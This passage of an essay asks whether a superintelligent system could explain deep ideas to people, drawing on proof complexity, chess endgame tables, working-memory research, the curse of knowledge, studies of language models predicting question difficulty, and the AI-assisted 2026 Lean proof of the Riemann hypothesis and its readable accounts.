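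Optimists can argue from logical depth, which measures the work of reaching a result, because the explainer can do that work in advance. Anyone who has factored 2¹³⁶ + 1 can read out the largest prime factor in less than a minute, and the listener can confirm by long division that it is a factor. Bennett proved that no fast, deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he calls a slow growth law. An explanation that brings a listener to something deep in an afternoon must therefore already contain the work. Such explanations are hard to find but can be easy to follow, and a superintelligent system seems well suited to finding them.

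The sceptics can reply that a listener may learn the result without learning the reason for it. After the long division she knows that the number is a factor, but not why it is this number rather than another. As far as anyone knows, the only answer is the calculation itself. The explainer can always save her some work by giving her more of the intermediate steps, but that makes the explanation longer.

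### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

The length of a proof also depends on what the reader is willing to assume. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that adding an axiom to a system can make some of its proofs enormously shorter. The easiest example is a sentence about itself, written in the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers:

"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols."

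Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols." A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, so no one could write out a proof that long, even using one atom per symbol. If the statement had a shorter proof, that proof could be checked line by line within Peano arithmetic, which would prove that a shorter proof exists. This contradicts the statement, so the axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the statement is therefore true. It can also be proved in Peano arithmetic, by checking every text shorter than a googolplex symbols and finding that none of them is a proof of it, but doing so takes more than a googolplex symbols.

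The argument in the last paragraph takes about a hundred words. It is so much shorter because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. With that assumption as an extra axiom, the argument becomes a short formal proof.

Harvey Friedman later found examples that don't refer to themselves. One is about trees, meaning branching diagrams. If a sequence of trees is long enough, and the first tree has at most 11 points, the second at most 12 and so on, then some tree in the sequence fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but the number of symbols in its shortest proof is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. A stronger system that also covers infinite sets of numbers has a short proof.

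Optimists take this to mean that a very long proof may be long only because people are using the wrong assumptions. Even if every proof from a given set of axioms is unreadable, the idea may still be explainable, because a superintelligent system might find a new assumption that people would accept once they saw it. The googolplex sentence supports their view, since its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is too long for anyone to read, yet a patient lay listener can understand why it is true.

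Adding an axiom can shorten a proof, but the listener needs a reason to believe the axiom. Most people accept that the rules of arithmetic are consistent, but they can't judge the much stronger axioms that set theorists study, and some set theorists have doubts about those themselves. In the extreme case, one can add the theorem being proved as an axiom, which gives a one-line proof that explains nothing. There is also a theorem that supports the sceptics. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic, some fairly short statements can be proved, but only by proofs too long for anyone to read. Adding an axiom shortens some of those proofs but not others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the remaining statements is interesting.

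### What fits in an hour

The rate at which speech carries information limits how much an explainer can convey in an hour. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied each reader's speed in syllables per second by the language's average information per syllable, which depends on how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before. A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people talk more slowly in languages with more information per syllable, so the rates are similar, averaging about 39 bits a second.

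An hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits, or 17.5 kilobytes. A photograph on a phone usually takes up more than a hundred times as much. The speech estimate is generous, because the readers had practised the texts and Coupé and colleagues cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds. They also measured syllables rather than meaning, so an hour of nonsense could score as highly as a physics lecture. A diagram would help, as would a listener who already knew something relevant. An idea fits into an hour of talk only if its conditional complexity, given what the listener knows, is under 140,000 bits.

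If an idea takes ten hours to explain, an explainer who has only one hour must leave out nine-tenths of the explanation. She can start with accidental details, like the exact order of the coin tosses. She can also leave out steps that the listener can work out for himself, though he needs part of the hour to do so. And she can ask him to take some results on trust, as Einstein and Infeld did.

Leaving out detail does not make an explanation unfaithful as long as the real reason is still there. For example, a complete account of why summer is warm would include the atmosphere and the slow warming of the oceans. A simpler one says only that the Earth's axis leans, so that in June the northern half is tipped towards the Sun and gets longer days and a higher Sun. Saying that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer is even shorter, but it gives the wrong reason, since the Earth is closest in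 early January. A listener who knows about the tilt can work out that June is winter in Australia, while one who heard about the distance will expect June to be hot there too.

An explainer who is short of time may also tell the easy part of an idea and let the listener think it is the whole. For example, an explainer would mislead the listener by offering Lagrange's puzzle about rearranging letters as the reason every method fails for fifth-degree equations, when it only shows why Lagrange's method fails.

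### Chess endgames

Chess is a test case in which a computer has the right answer and people can ask for the reason. An endgame table lists every possible position with a small number of pieces and gives the result if both players play perfectly. To build one, a computer starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks the positions in which White can give mate on the next move, then those in which every move by Black leads to one of these, then those in which White can move to a position in that second group, and so on. It does the same for Black's wins, and every position left unmarked is a draw.

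A lay listener can follow that description in a few minutes, and a program that carries it out can be quite short, but the tables themselves are enormous. According to ChessBase's *8-piece endgame tablebases* (2022), the most compact complete set for seven pieces takes up well over 18 terabytes, which would take more than 115,000 years to read aloud at 39 bits a second. So the tables have a short description, but generating them from it takes a huge amount of computation. The listener can understand why the tables are right without understanding any of the moves in them.

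Some of the wins are very long. In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which White forces mate in 262 moves. The seven-piece record, found in the Lomonosov tables in 2012, is 549 moves. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who studies eight-piece endings, prefers to count moves only until a capture, a promotion or mate, because an easy opening phase can inflate the count to mate. In the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn after six moves, and the real difficulty begins there. By his count, the seven-piece record is 517 moves. *Eight-piece tablebases* describes an expectation that records would roughly double with each added piece, to a thousand or so moves with eight. The longest eight-piece win without pawns that Bourzutschky had found by 2022 took 584 moves.

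People can understand some of the entries in the tables. A king and rook can always mate a lone king in 16 moves or fewer, and beginners learn to do it by confining the lone king with the rook and driving it to the edge of the board. This method is often slower than the table's, but it shows why the rook wins. Winning with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves, yet the Russian analyst Alexey Troitsky worked out much of that ending by hand long before the tables confirmed it.

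Short explanations of endgames can also be wrong. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops with a fortress, a defensive position that the attacker can't break. The tables later showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves.

For many moves in the longest wins, nobody knows a reason shorter than the search. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of Stiller's wins and felt that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. If you ask why the king must go to one square and not the next, the answer is that the computer followed up every alternative and found that each one draws or takes longer.

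David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested online that a superhuman chess program still plays chess, so people can mostly follow what it does. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, replied that the endgame tables are inscrutable. When a table plays out a mate in 50, he argued, any feeling that we understand it is largely an illusion, because the moves depend on the whole tree of possibilities and not on a small idea like a knight fork. He thought there is probably nothing in the tables to understand, even for an arbitrarily intelligent mind, just as there is probably no reason why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

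Manheim answered that exhaustive search isn't the same as intelligence, and that programs owe their advantage in these endings to memory and looking further ahead, not to better judgement. In a much larger field, such as the design of viruses or tiny machines, the number of possibilities grows so fast that a superintelligent system couldn't search them all either. It won't find the best designs if that requires exhaustive search, as in these endgames, but if it can find them by insight, it may do things that people can't understand. Another participant suggested that an elegant account of these endgames might exist after all, and that chess programs have too little information about people to write the textbook.

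If Gwern is right, the endgames contain no idea to explain, so they aren't a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system could explain any deep idea. The system would know the best move from the table, as everyone else does. But he was right to say "probably", because in general nobody can show that a shorter reason doesn't exist. His comparison with pi shows why caution is needed. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a formula that gives a chosen binary digit of pi without calculating the digits before it, a shortcut that few mathematicians had expected, though it still doesn't explain why the digit is a 0 or a 1.

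There may also be an explanation longer than a one-sentence reason but shorter than a complete search. Perhaps a few thousand rules of thumb, each with its exceptions, would pick out the right move in nearly all of these endings. A system that had found them would have an understanding of the endings that the tables don't provide. A professional player could learn many of the rules over several years, but someone with only an afternoon would have time for about a dozen.

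## What limits the listener and the explainer

An hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits, but a listener can't store it all and make sense of it later. She has to keep several parts of an explanation in mind together long enough to see how they fit, and people can hold very few at once. Explainers, meanwhile, misjudge what other people don't know. A more intelligent explainer might avoid that mistake, but the listener's memory would still be just as limited.

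### About four things at a time

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, gathered evidence that people can repeat about seven items from a list they have just heard. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed later research in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and argued that seven was only a rough estimate and that the real limit is three to five *chunks*. A chunk is a group of things so firmly linked in memory that they count as one. The letters C, A and T are three chunks to a child learning the alphabet and one to an adult, who reads them as a word.

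People do better than this when they can repeat a list under their breath. In 2009 Zhijian Chen and Cowan prevented that by having young adults say "the" over and over while they memorised words. The participants remembered about three units, whether each unit was a single word or a pair of words they had already learned to associate, so they remembered about twice as many words with pairs.

To follow an explanation, a listener usually has to relate the items to each other as well as remember them. Suppose that fertiliser helps tomatoes more in wet soil than in dry soil, which is an interaction between two variables. If that difference is greater in sun than in shade, the interaction involves three variables, and if the sun makes more of a difference to one variety of tomato than to another, it involves four. Nobody can understand the four-variable interaction by considering the variables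 one at a time.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues showed people graphs of statistical interactions and asked what the graphs meant. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. The participants were academics used to such data, and they had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting can't have been the whole problem. Even if each variable has only two settings, five variables have 32 combinations.

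People's confidence fell along with their accuracy, according to the University of Queensland (2005), so they apparently noticed that they no longer understood. But the university also quoted a warning that overloaded workers may simplify a task by ignoring some of the variables. A listener who does this may come away sure that fertiliser works best in wet soil, having ignored the effects of sun and plant variety.

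Most explanations can be broken into smaller parts, unlike the problems deliberately chosen for the experiment. When a recipe says to cream butter, sugar and eggs together, a cook doesn't think about them separately.

### How experts get round the limit

Experts have chunks that other people lack, though, as the course notes *Expertise and bias* point out, they don't generally have better working memories. A mathematician who reads that every finite group of odd order is solvable has three or four things to think about. For someone who learned the word "group" an hour ago, that word alone means a collection of objects, a way of combining any two of them, and several rules that the combining must obey. That fills her working memory before she reaches "solvable", which describes how a group is built up from simpler ones.

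Miller describes an experiment that shows why this takes time. Sidney Smith taught 20 people to translate strings of ones and zeros into ordinary digits. In groups of three, for example, 101 becomes 5 and 110 becomes 6, so 101110011001 becomes 5631. After a few minutes' study everyone could remember longer strings, but the improvement was smaller than Smith and Miller had expected. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was automatic, and could repeat about 40 ones and zeros without a mistake.

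Anyone can explain Smith's rule in a minute, but his memory improved so much because he practiced using it, which nobody could have done for him. Much of the difference between a lay listener and an expert probably comes from this kind of practice. The listener can agree with every word of a definition and still have to spell it out to herself each time it comes up.

### Inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, uses the term *inferential distance* for the number of steps between what a listener already believes and what someone wants to explain. It is roughly similar to conditional complexity, but measured in steps instead of bits. In 2007 he argued that people habitually underestimate it, perhaps because our ancestors lived in small groups where everyone knew much the same things and one step was usually enough to explain something.

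A doctor explaining to a patient from 1750 why penicillin won't cure a cold would need several steps. The patient believes that colds come from damp air, so she would first have to persuade him that bacteria, living things too small to see, cause many diseases. She would then explain that colds come from something else, viruses, which multiply inside the body's cells. Finally, she would tell him that penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from building their walls, and that viruses have no such walls. If she started with "penicillin only works on bacteria", he would hear a claim about creatures he has no reason to believe in. Most patients today already accept the first step, so they need a shorter explanation.

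A listener is more likely to get lost in a long chain of reasoning than in a short one. If she has a 90 percent chance of following each step, and every step depends on the one before, she has a 66 percent chance of getting through four steps and a 12 percent chance of getting through twenty. An explainer can improve those odds by checking that she understands each step and going back when she doesn't, but this takes more time.

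Even an explanation with only a few steps can be hard to follow if the listener has never met anything like the thing described. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in a memo in 1989, and nobody did much about it. His boss wrote "Vague, but exciting" on his copy. Berners-Lee later recalled how difficult it was to explain the web when words such as "click" didn't yet have their present meaning. He could show people a link that opened another page, but they had seen that on CD-ROMs. The demonstration couldn't show them what it would be like when a link could lead to a page on almost any computer in the world.

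A ten-year-old now finds this obvious because she has used it. Berners-Lee surely understood the web better than she does, so his difficulty is evidence against the saying attributed to Einstein. (His boss may have had a point about "vague", though, since nobody had built the web yet and some of the idea was probably unsettled.)

### The curse of knowledge

Berners-Lee could at least tell that people weren't following him, but explainers often can't. In her Stanford doctoral thesis, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, Newton (1990) asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs for a listener to identify. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120, or 1 in 40. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, and find it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

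Economists call this the *curse of knowledge*, and some have described it with a simple formula. A person who knows more than someone else estimates the other's view as

w × (his own view) + (1 − w) × (the other person's actual view).

If w is 0, a person judges correctly what someone else knows, and if w is 1, he assumes that everybody knows what he knows. A tapper recognises his own song 100 percent of the time and a listener recognises it 2.5 percent of the time. The tappers' estimate of 50 percent therefore makes w about 0.49, which means they had moved roughly halfway from their own point of view to the listener's.

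Tapping is an unusually poor way to communicate, and a tapper who stopped after ten seconds to ask the listener to name the song would have discovered his mistake. But people make the same mistake with ordinary facts. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* describes four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. People's own knowledge consistently distorts such estimates, and warning them doesn't seem to help much.

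In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds tested whether expertise makes the problem worse. She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to complete tasks on a cellphone. The experts, who were salespeople, underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did, and techniques meant to correct the error made little difference.

Teachers who know a subject well can misjudge what beginners find hard, which researchers call the *expert blind spot*. For example, a waiter works for 6 hours, gets 30 dollars in tips and goes home with 90 dollars. What is his hourly wage? The same problem in algebra is 6x + 30 = 90. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino found in 2003 that trainee teachers with more mathematical education were more likely to expect students to find the equation easier than the story. Students new to algebra tend to do better with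 the story, because they can work backwards from the 90 dollars without algebra.

These studies show that knowing more about a subject can make a person worse at judging what a beginner needs to hear. The belief that deep understanding leads to simple explanation doesn't account for this effect. The studies don't show that ignorant people explain better, since someone who can't use the phone can't teach anyone else to use it.

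Experts may also be unable to say what they know. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied replies to children's mistakes in arithmetic. They gave the language model GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People who had never tutored maths then wrote replies. Some used GPT-4o's steps, some used a guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with expert tutors, and some had no guide.

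On a ten-point scale, novices' replies scored 0.84 points below experts' when the novices had no guide. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews. With the model's steps, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, effectively level. However, GPT-4o also did the scoring. The model's steps had a clear advantage over the interview guide in how caring the replies sounded, but the two guides did not differ significantly in how useful the replies were. The conversations were old ones, so no child learned anything from the replies.

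### Do stronger models know what people find hard?

A superintelligent system could be severely affected by the curse of knowledge, because nearly everything would be easy for it. Or it could be unaffected, because working out what a listener doesn't know is an intellectual task, and by definition the system would far exceed the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Nobody can test this yet, but researchers have tested whether language models can predict which exam questions people get wrong, and whether stronger models do it better. They usually compare a model's ranking of the questions by difficulty with a ranking based on real candidates' results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

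Human experts are not hard to beat at judging what students will find difficult. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three professors to estimate how many students would correctly answer each of 112 true-or-false questions from two university machine learning courses. The best correlation between a professor's estimates and the students' results was 0.21 for one course and 0.24 for the other, while Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 0.28 and 0.35.

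In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well more than 20 models could estimate how hard people find exam questions. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading exam, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The average correlation between estimated and actual difficulty was 0.24 for GPT-3.5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.34 for the newer and more capable GPT-5. The models also agreed with each other more than with the human results. Li and colleagues blame a curse of knowledge, meaning that those who know a subject well struggle to see what others find hard. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70 percent were each answered correctly by more than nine in ten of the models.

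That can't be the whole explanation, because the results differ by subject. On SAT maths, GPT-3.5 scored 0.40 and GPT-5 only 0.25. On the medical exam, scores rose instead, from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 to 0.36 for GPT-5, although the medical questions were easier for the models as a group than the maths.

The medical trend continues in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), which tested 12 models on 201 questions from the same medical collection and 158 from an exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 did best, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. A system trained specially for the task won a 2024 competition on the same 201 questions with only 0.25. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), by the same researchers, asked models which of two questions more people would get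 wrong. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was right about 64 percent of the time on both exams, beating two models with about four times as many parameters. Its slightly smaller predecessor, Gemma 3, was right 56 and 53 percent of the time.

Stronger models still badly underestimate how hard the questions are. Xiong and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100, which should average about 50. One version of GPT-5.6 gave the medical questions an average rating of 19 and never went above 68. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found the same problem with reading and writing questions for college admission. GPT-5.4 labelled only 3 of 65 hard questions as hard and 37 as easy, while the older GPT-4.1, on its best settings, labelled 28 as hard. GPT-5 agreed best with the real difficulty levels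 when it did the least reasoning before answering.

An explainer that ranks the steps of an idea correctly by difficulty but underestimates how hard they all are will give the most time to the hardest step and too little time to every step. Answering an exam question is different from following an explanation, and a model that predicts exam scores poorly might still respond well to a confused listener. But the cellphone salespeople also underestimated difficulty.

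### Pretending not to know

A good teacher might try to imagine being a pupil, but this is hard, and language models struggle with it too. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer the SAT reading questions as a weak student would, its score rose from 97.6 to 97.8 percent. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models playing novices reasoned more wordily, coherently and confidently than real novices, who hesitate and lose track of their reasoning.

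In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success by simulating whole classes. They used 631 maths questions from a national assessment of American schoolchildren. When they asked models what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the estimates had almost no relation to the real figures. They then had each model answer as 300 pupils of varying ability. The combined results from the three best models correlated with the real figures at 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the age group. Models that were worse at maths often gave better predictions. For example, a version of Gemma 2 that could solve only 72 percent of the questions predicted the results better than a Llama model that could solve 92 percent.

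Even the best of these classes were poor guides to how children go wrong. The imaginary pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47 percent of the questions, while random guessing would match on 20 to 25 percent. An explainer needs to know how a child went wrong more than what the child scored. Two children may both say that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, but they need different help if one believes that fractions add that way and the other copied the answer from her neighbour.

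Some of these limits look fixable. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model could learn a wide range of students' algebra misconceptions without getting worse at solving problems correctly, but only if its training included the steps of the mistaken solutions. Zotos and colleagues trained a small program on past exam results, relying mainly on how uncertain various language models were about each answer. Its best correlations were 0.85 and 0.58, far above those of the professors and Gemini, though they rest on only about a dozen test questions per course.

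Watching the learner helps too. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), models were given the route an imaginary learner had taken through a network of paths with rewards along them, and could reveal one path the learner might not know about. Most models did about as well as people, and their choices fitted best with a strategy of inferring from the route which paths the learner didn't know about. This is much simpler than finding out what someone misunderstands about quantum mechanics, but it suggests that a system needn't rely on imagining a typical novice when it can observe a real one.

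To escape the curse of knowledge, a superintelligent system would need to be good at predicting people, not just at solving problems. The evidence so far is that this skill improves with the right data and sometimes with general ability.

### What a better explainer could change

An explainer who knew exactly what each listener believed could start in the right place and notice as soon as the listener got confused. Human explainers often miss this confusion because listeners hide it. Think Insights, a consultancy website, observes that junior staff are reluctant to tell a senior colleague that something made no sense, and that experts take their silence for understanding. People may find it easier to admit confusion to a machine, which could also check their understanding with small problems instead of asking whether they had understood.

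A good explainer can also reduce the number of things the listener has to think about at once. If water and sun affect how well the fertiliser works only by changing how damp the soil is, the explainer can replace both with dampness, reducing four variables to three. But if sunlight also matters in some other way, the simpler explanation will sometimes give the wrong answer. The explainer can find such replacements only where they exist. When there are none and five variables interact, a listener who can't relate five things will have to use a table or a computer, and she can then get the answer without understanding why it is right.

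The listener also needs time to practice. Suppose an idea depends on 300 unfamiliar concepts, and she needs half an hour's practice with each before she can treat it as a single item. That comes to 150 hours. A brilliant explainer might find a route that needs only half the concepts and exercises that take only half the time, which would leave 37.5 hours, about a working week. If the idea depended on 3,000 concepts, the same reductions would leave 375 hours, more than most people would give to a subject they never intend to work in.

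## The Riemann hypothesis proof: from 17 million lines of code to accounts people can read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on a large part of modern number theory, and since November 2026 many people have been using AI to help explain it. The first version was computer code that nobody could read. Within two weeks, written accounts had appeared, ranging from six pages to 1,687. They differ in who can read them and how much of the proof they leave out.

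### What the hypothesis states

A prime is a whole number above 1, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7, whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, but no simple rule gives the next one. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. For a million, it gives about 78,627, and the actual count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

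The estimate is wrong by 129, and the Riemann hypothesis is about how large this error can get. If the hypothesis is true, the error grows hardly faster than the square root of the number. For every x above 2,657, it is smaller than

√x × ln x ÷ 8π,

where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. For a million, that comes to about 550.

Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function,

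ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which Leonhard Euler had shown to equal a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann let s be a complex number, meaning a point on a plane with a horizontal "real" part and a vertical "imaginary" part, and extended the function to points where the sum has no total. He then asked where the function equals zero. It does so at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, these other zeros all have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of them, all on the line.

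Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes. A ripple from a zero on the line grows like √x, but one from a zero with real part 0.9 would grow much faster, like x to the power 0.9.

A lay listener can learn this much in an evening, and popular accounts often stop around this point. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, gave a shorter explanation to the Croatian website srednja.hr, then stopped and suggested that curious readers ask a chatbot to explain the zeta function slowly and in simple language.

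### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in Lean has to be exact enough for a computer to check every step. For example, Lean's main library defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some k. To prove that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, you start with k + k and have to produce a whole number whose double is k + k + 2. If you offer k + 1, the computer does the algebra and accepts the proof, but it would reject k + 2. A long proof consists of many steps like this, each of which can use any result the computer has already checked.

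A small program called the kernel checks the proof using a few fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, so a proof that passes several of them is very unlikely to contain a mistake, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

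A kernel can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is the one people care about. Someone could define "prime" wrongly and then prove a theorem about the wrong numbers. Such an error was fairly easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics, already had a definition that experts had reviewed. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. Someone who knows Lean can learn exactly what the code proves from those two files, but nothing about why it is true.

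### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge posted the proof on his website on 20 November 2026. According to MeteoWeb (2026), he had worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, which Hindustan Times describes. In the note, he said he had chosen the approach but that Claude had then "far outpaced me". He wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

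Checking the proof took about a day. On 21 November the organisations that coordinate Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that when he checked the proof at the University of Waterloo, all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the theorems and found no errors.

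Most people could do none of this and had to decide whom to believe by reputation. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, describes a woman who says she is a physics graduate student. On the day the proof came out, she claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw. She repeated her claims after the experts' statement, and accounts with large followings shared them.

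Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later explained that he finds large numbers extremely funny and had gone for length because he thought he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. The page count is therefore no evidence that Claude tried to explain the proof clearly and failed. Several reports took the figure literally, including Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* and The Algorithmic Bridge, and MeteoWeb was still repeating it in December. The code was much longer than it needed to be, though, and Alpöge wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

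### The idea in outline

Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a statement like the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov could use a calculus technique there that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Hindustan Times reports that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

Roughly, the argument compares which primes divide some specially constructed numbers with how large those numbers are. The two are linked because a limit on the size of a whole number other than 0 also limits the primes that can divide it. For example, if 2, 3, 5 and 7 all divide such a number, it is at least 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. If the number is below 1,000, the different primes that divide it must multiply to less than 1,000.

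Alpöge and Claude constructed numbers that certain primes must divide many times, and worked out how large those numbers could be. Comparing this divisibility with the size limit shows that a certain sum over primes can't exceed its expected value by much more than √x.

The rest is fairly standard. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the sum would sometimes rise above the ceiling, so there is no such zero. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

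This outline is accurate, and a lay listener can follow it in a few minutes, but it leaves out how to construct the numbers, which is most of the work. Slijepčević told srednja.hr that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours of the announcement, but that they covered only the top 15 to 20 percent of the proof. The main technical idea was the exact construction of an object called a theta tower. He compared it to a very deep hole that his team had to dig out layer by layer, and he thinks the most valuable mathematics is probably at the bottom. Someone who knows only the outline can explain why a ceiling would be enough to prove the hypothesis, but has to trust that one exists.

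### Shorter code and longer books

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted two rewritten versions of the code. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein ran the compact version through six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it.

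At ten seconds a line, reading the original code would take about 47,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work. The compact version would take about 210 hours. That pace is optimistic for such dense code, and only someone who knows both Lean and advanced number theory could follow it. Techno-Science (2026) points out that shortening the code doesn't make the proof easy to understand.

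The code omits no logical step, but it gives readers little idea of which steps matter and which are routine. People who prove a theorem learn the difference through months of failed attempts, and some of what they learn gets into what they write. The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, calls this surrounding insight a "penumbra". According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, he has warned that a machine's proof can be completely correct and still lack it.

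Michael Rubinstein was meanwhile writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The first version, at 164 pages, came out the day after the announcement, and a 265-page version followed a day later. The guide is for people trained in analytic number theory, the study of primes using functions like zeta. Rubinstein shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the ceiling on the sum over primes, together with two other estimates that he proves from published theorems. He also works through the simplest case of the construction in full. He doesn't prove the ceiling, but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright.

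Others produced much longer texts. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 1,155-page account by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki and a 1,687-page one by the rh-lean-roadmap project. A specialist can use them to follow the argument step by step and compare it with the code. AI did much of the work on both, and when the article appeared nobody had independently reviewed either in full. The kernels checked the code but not the prose, so if an AI misdescribed a step while translating it, the mistake would stay in the text until a person noticed.

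Slijepčević and his colleagues in Zagreb also wrote out the whole proof, and they think they were the first. Several dozen AI agents worked on the hardest part for four days. The mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost in what Slijepčević called the very complex and "dirty" structure of the original. He considers the result more a feat of engineering than of mathematics. Some key steps turned out to use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, who aren't named in the code.

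Slijepčević says a professional mathematician can now read and check the whole proof, but that doing so would probably take several years. Tao thinks the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures that connect distant areas of mathematics. Another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, commented that it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past fifty years.

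### Six pages "for humans"

The shortest account so far is Holtz (2026), *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which appeared on 2 December and is six pages long. Holtz takes a sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She proves that if a weighted average of these values stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero off the critical line would push the average above that ceiling, so the fourth powers alone are enough to detect it.

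Olga Holtz's note is short largely because it leaves out the hardest part, the proof that the average stays below the ceiling. Holtz, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, states in her abstract that she does not prove this, with the word "not" in italics. She restates what remains to be proved in a tidier form, but readers who want the proof have to go back to the code or to one of the long accounts.

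The "humans" in the note's title are mathematicians. The abstract mentions Mellin transforms, a quadratic large sieve and iterated theta lifts, and a lay listener would be lost by the end of its first sentence. MeteoWeb reports that Holtz had help from ChatGPT and says the note finally makes the heart of the discovery accessible. That may be fair for a number theorist, who could probably read the six pages in an afternoon and would then know exactly which inequality to study.

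### What an illustrated page can explain

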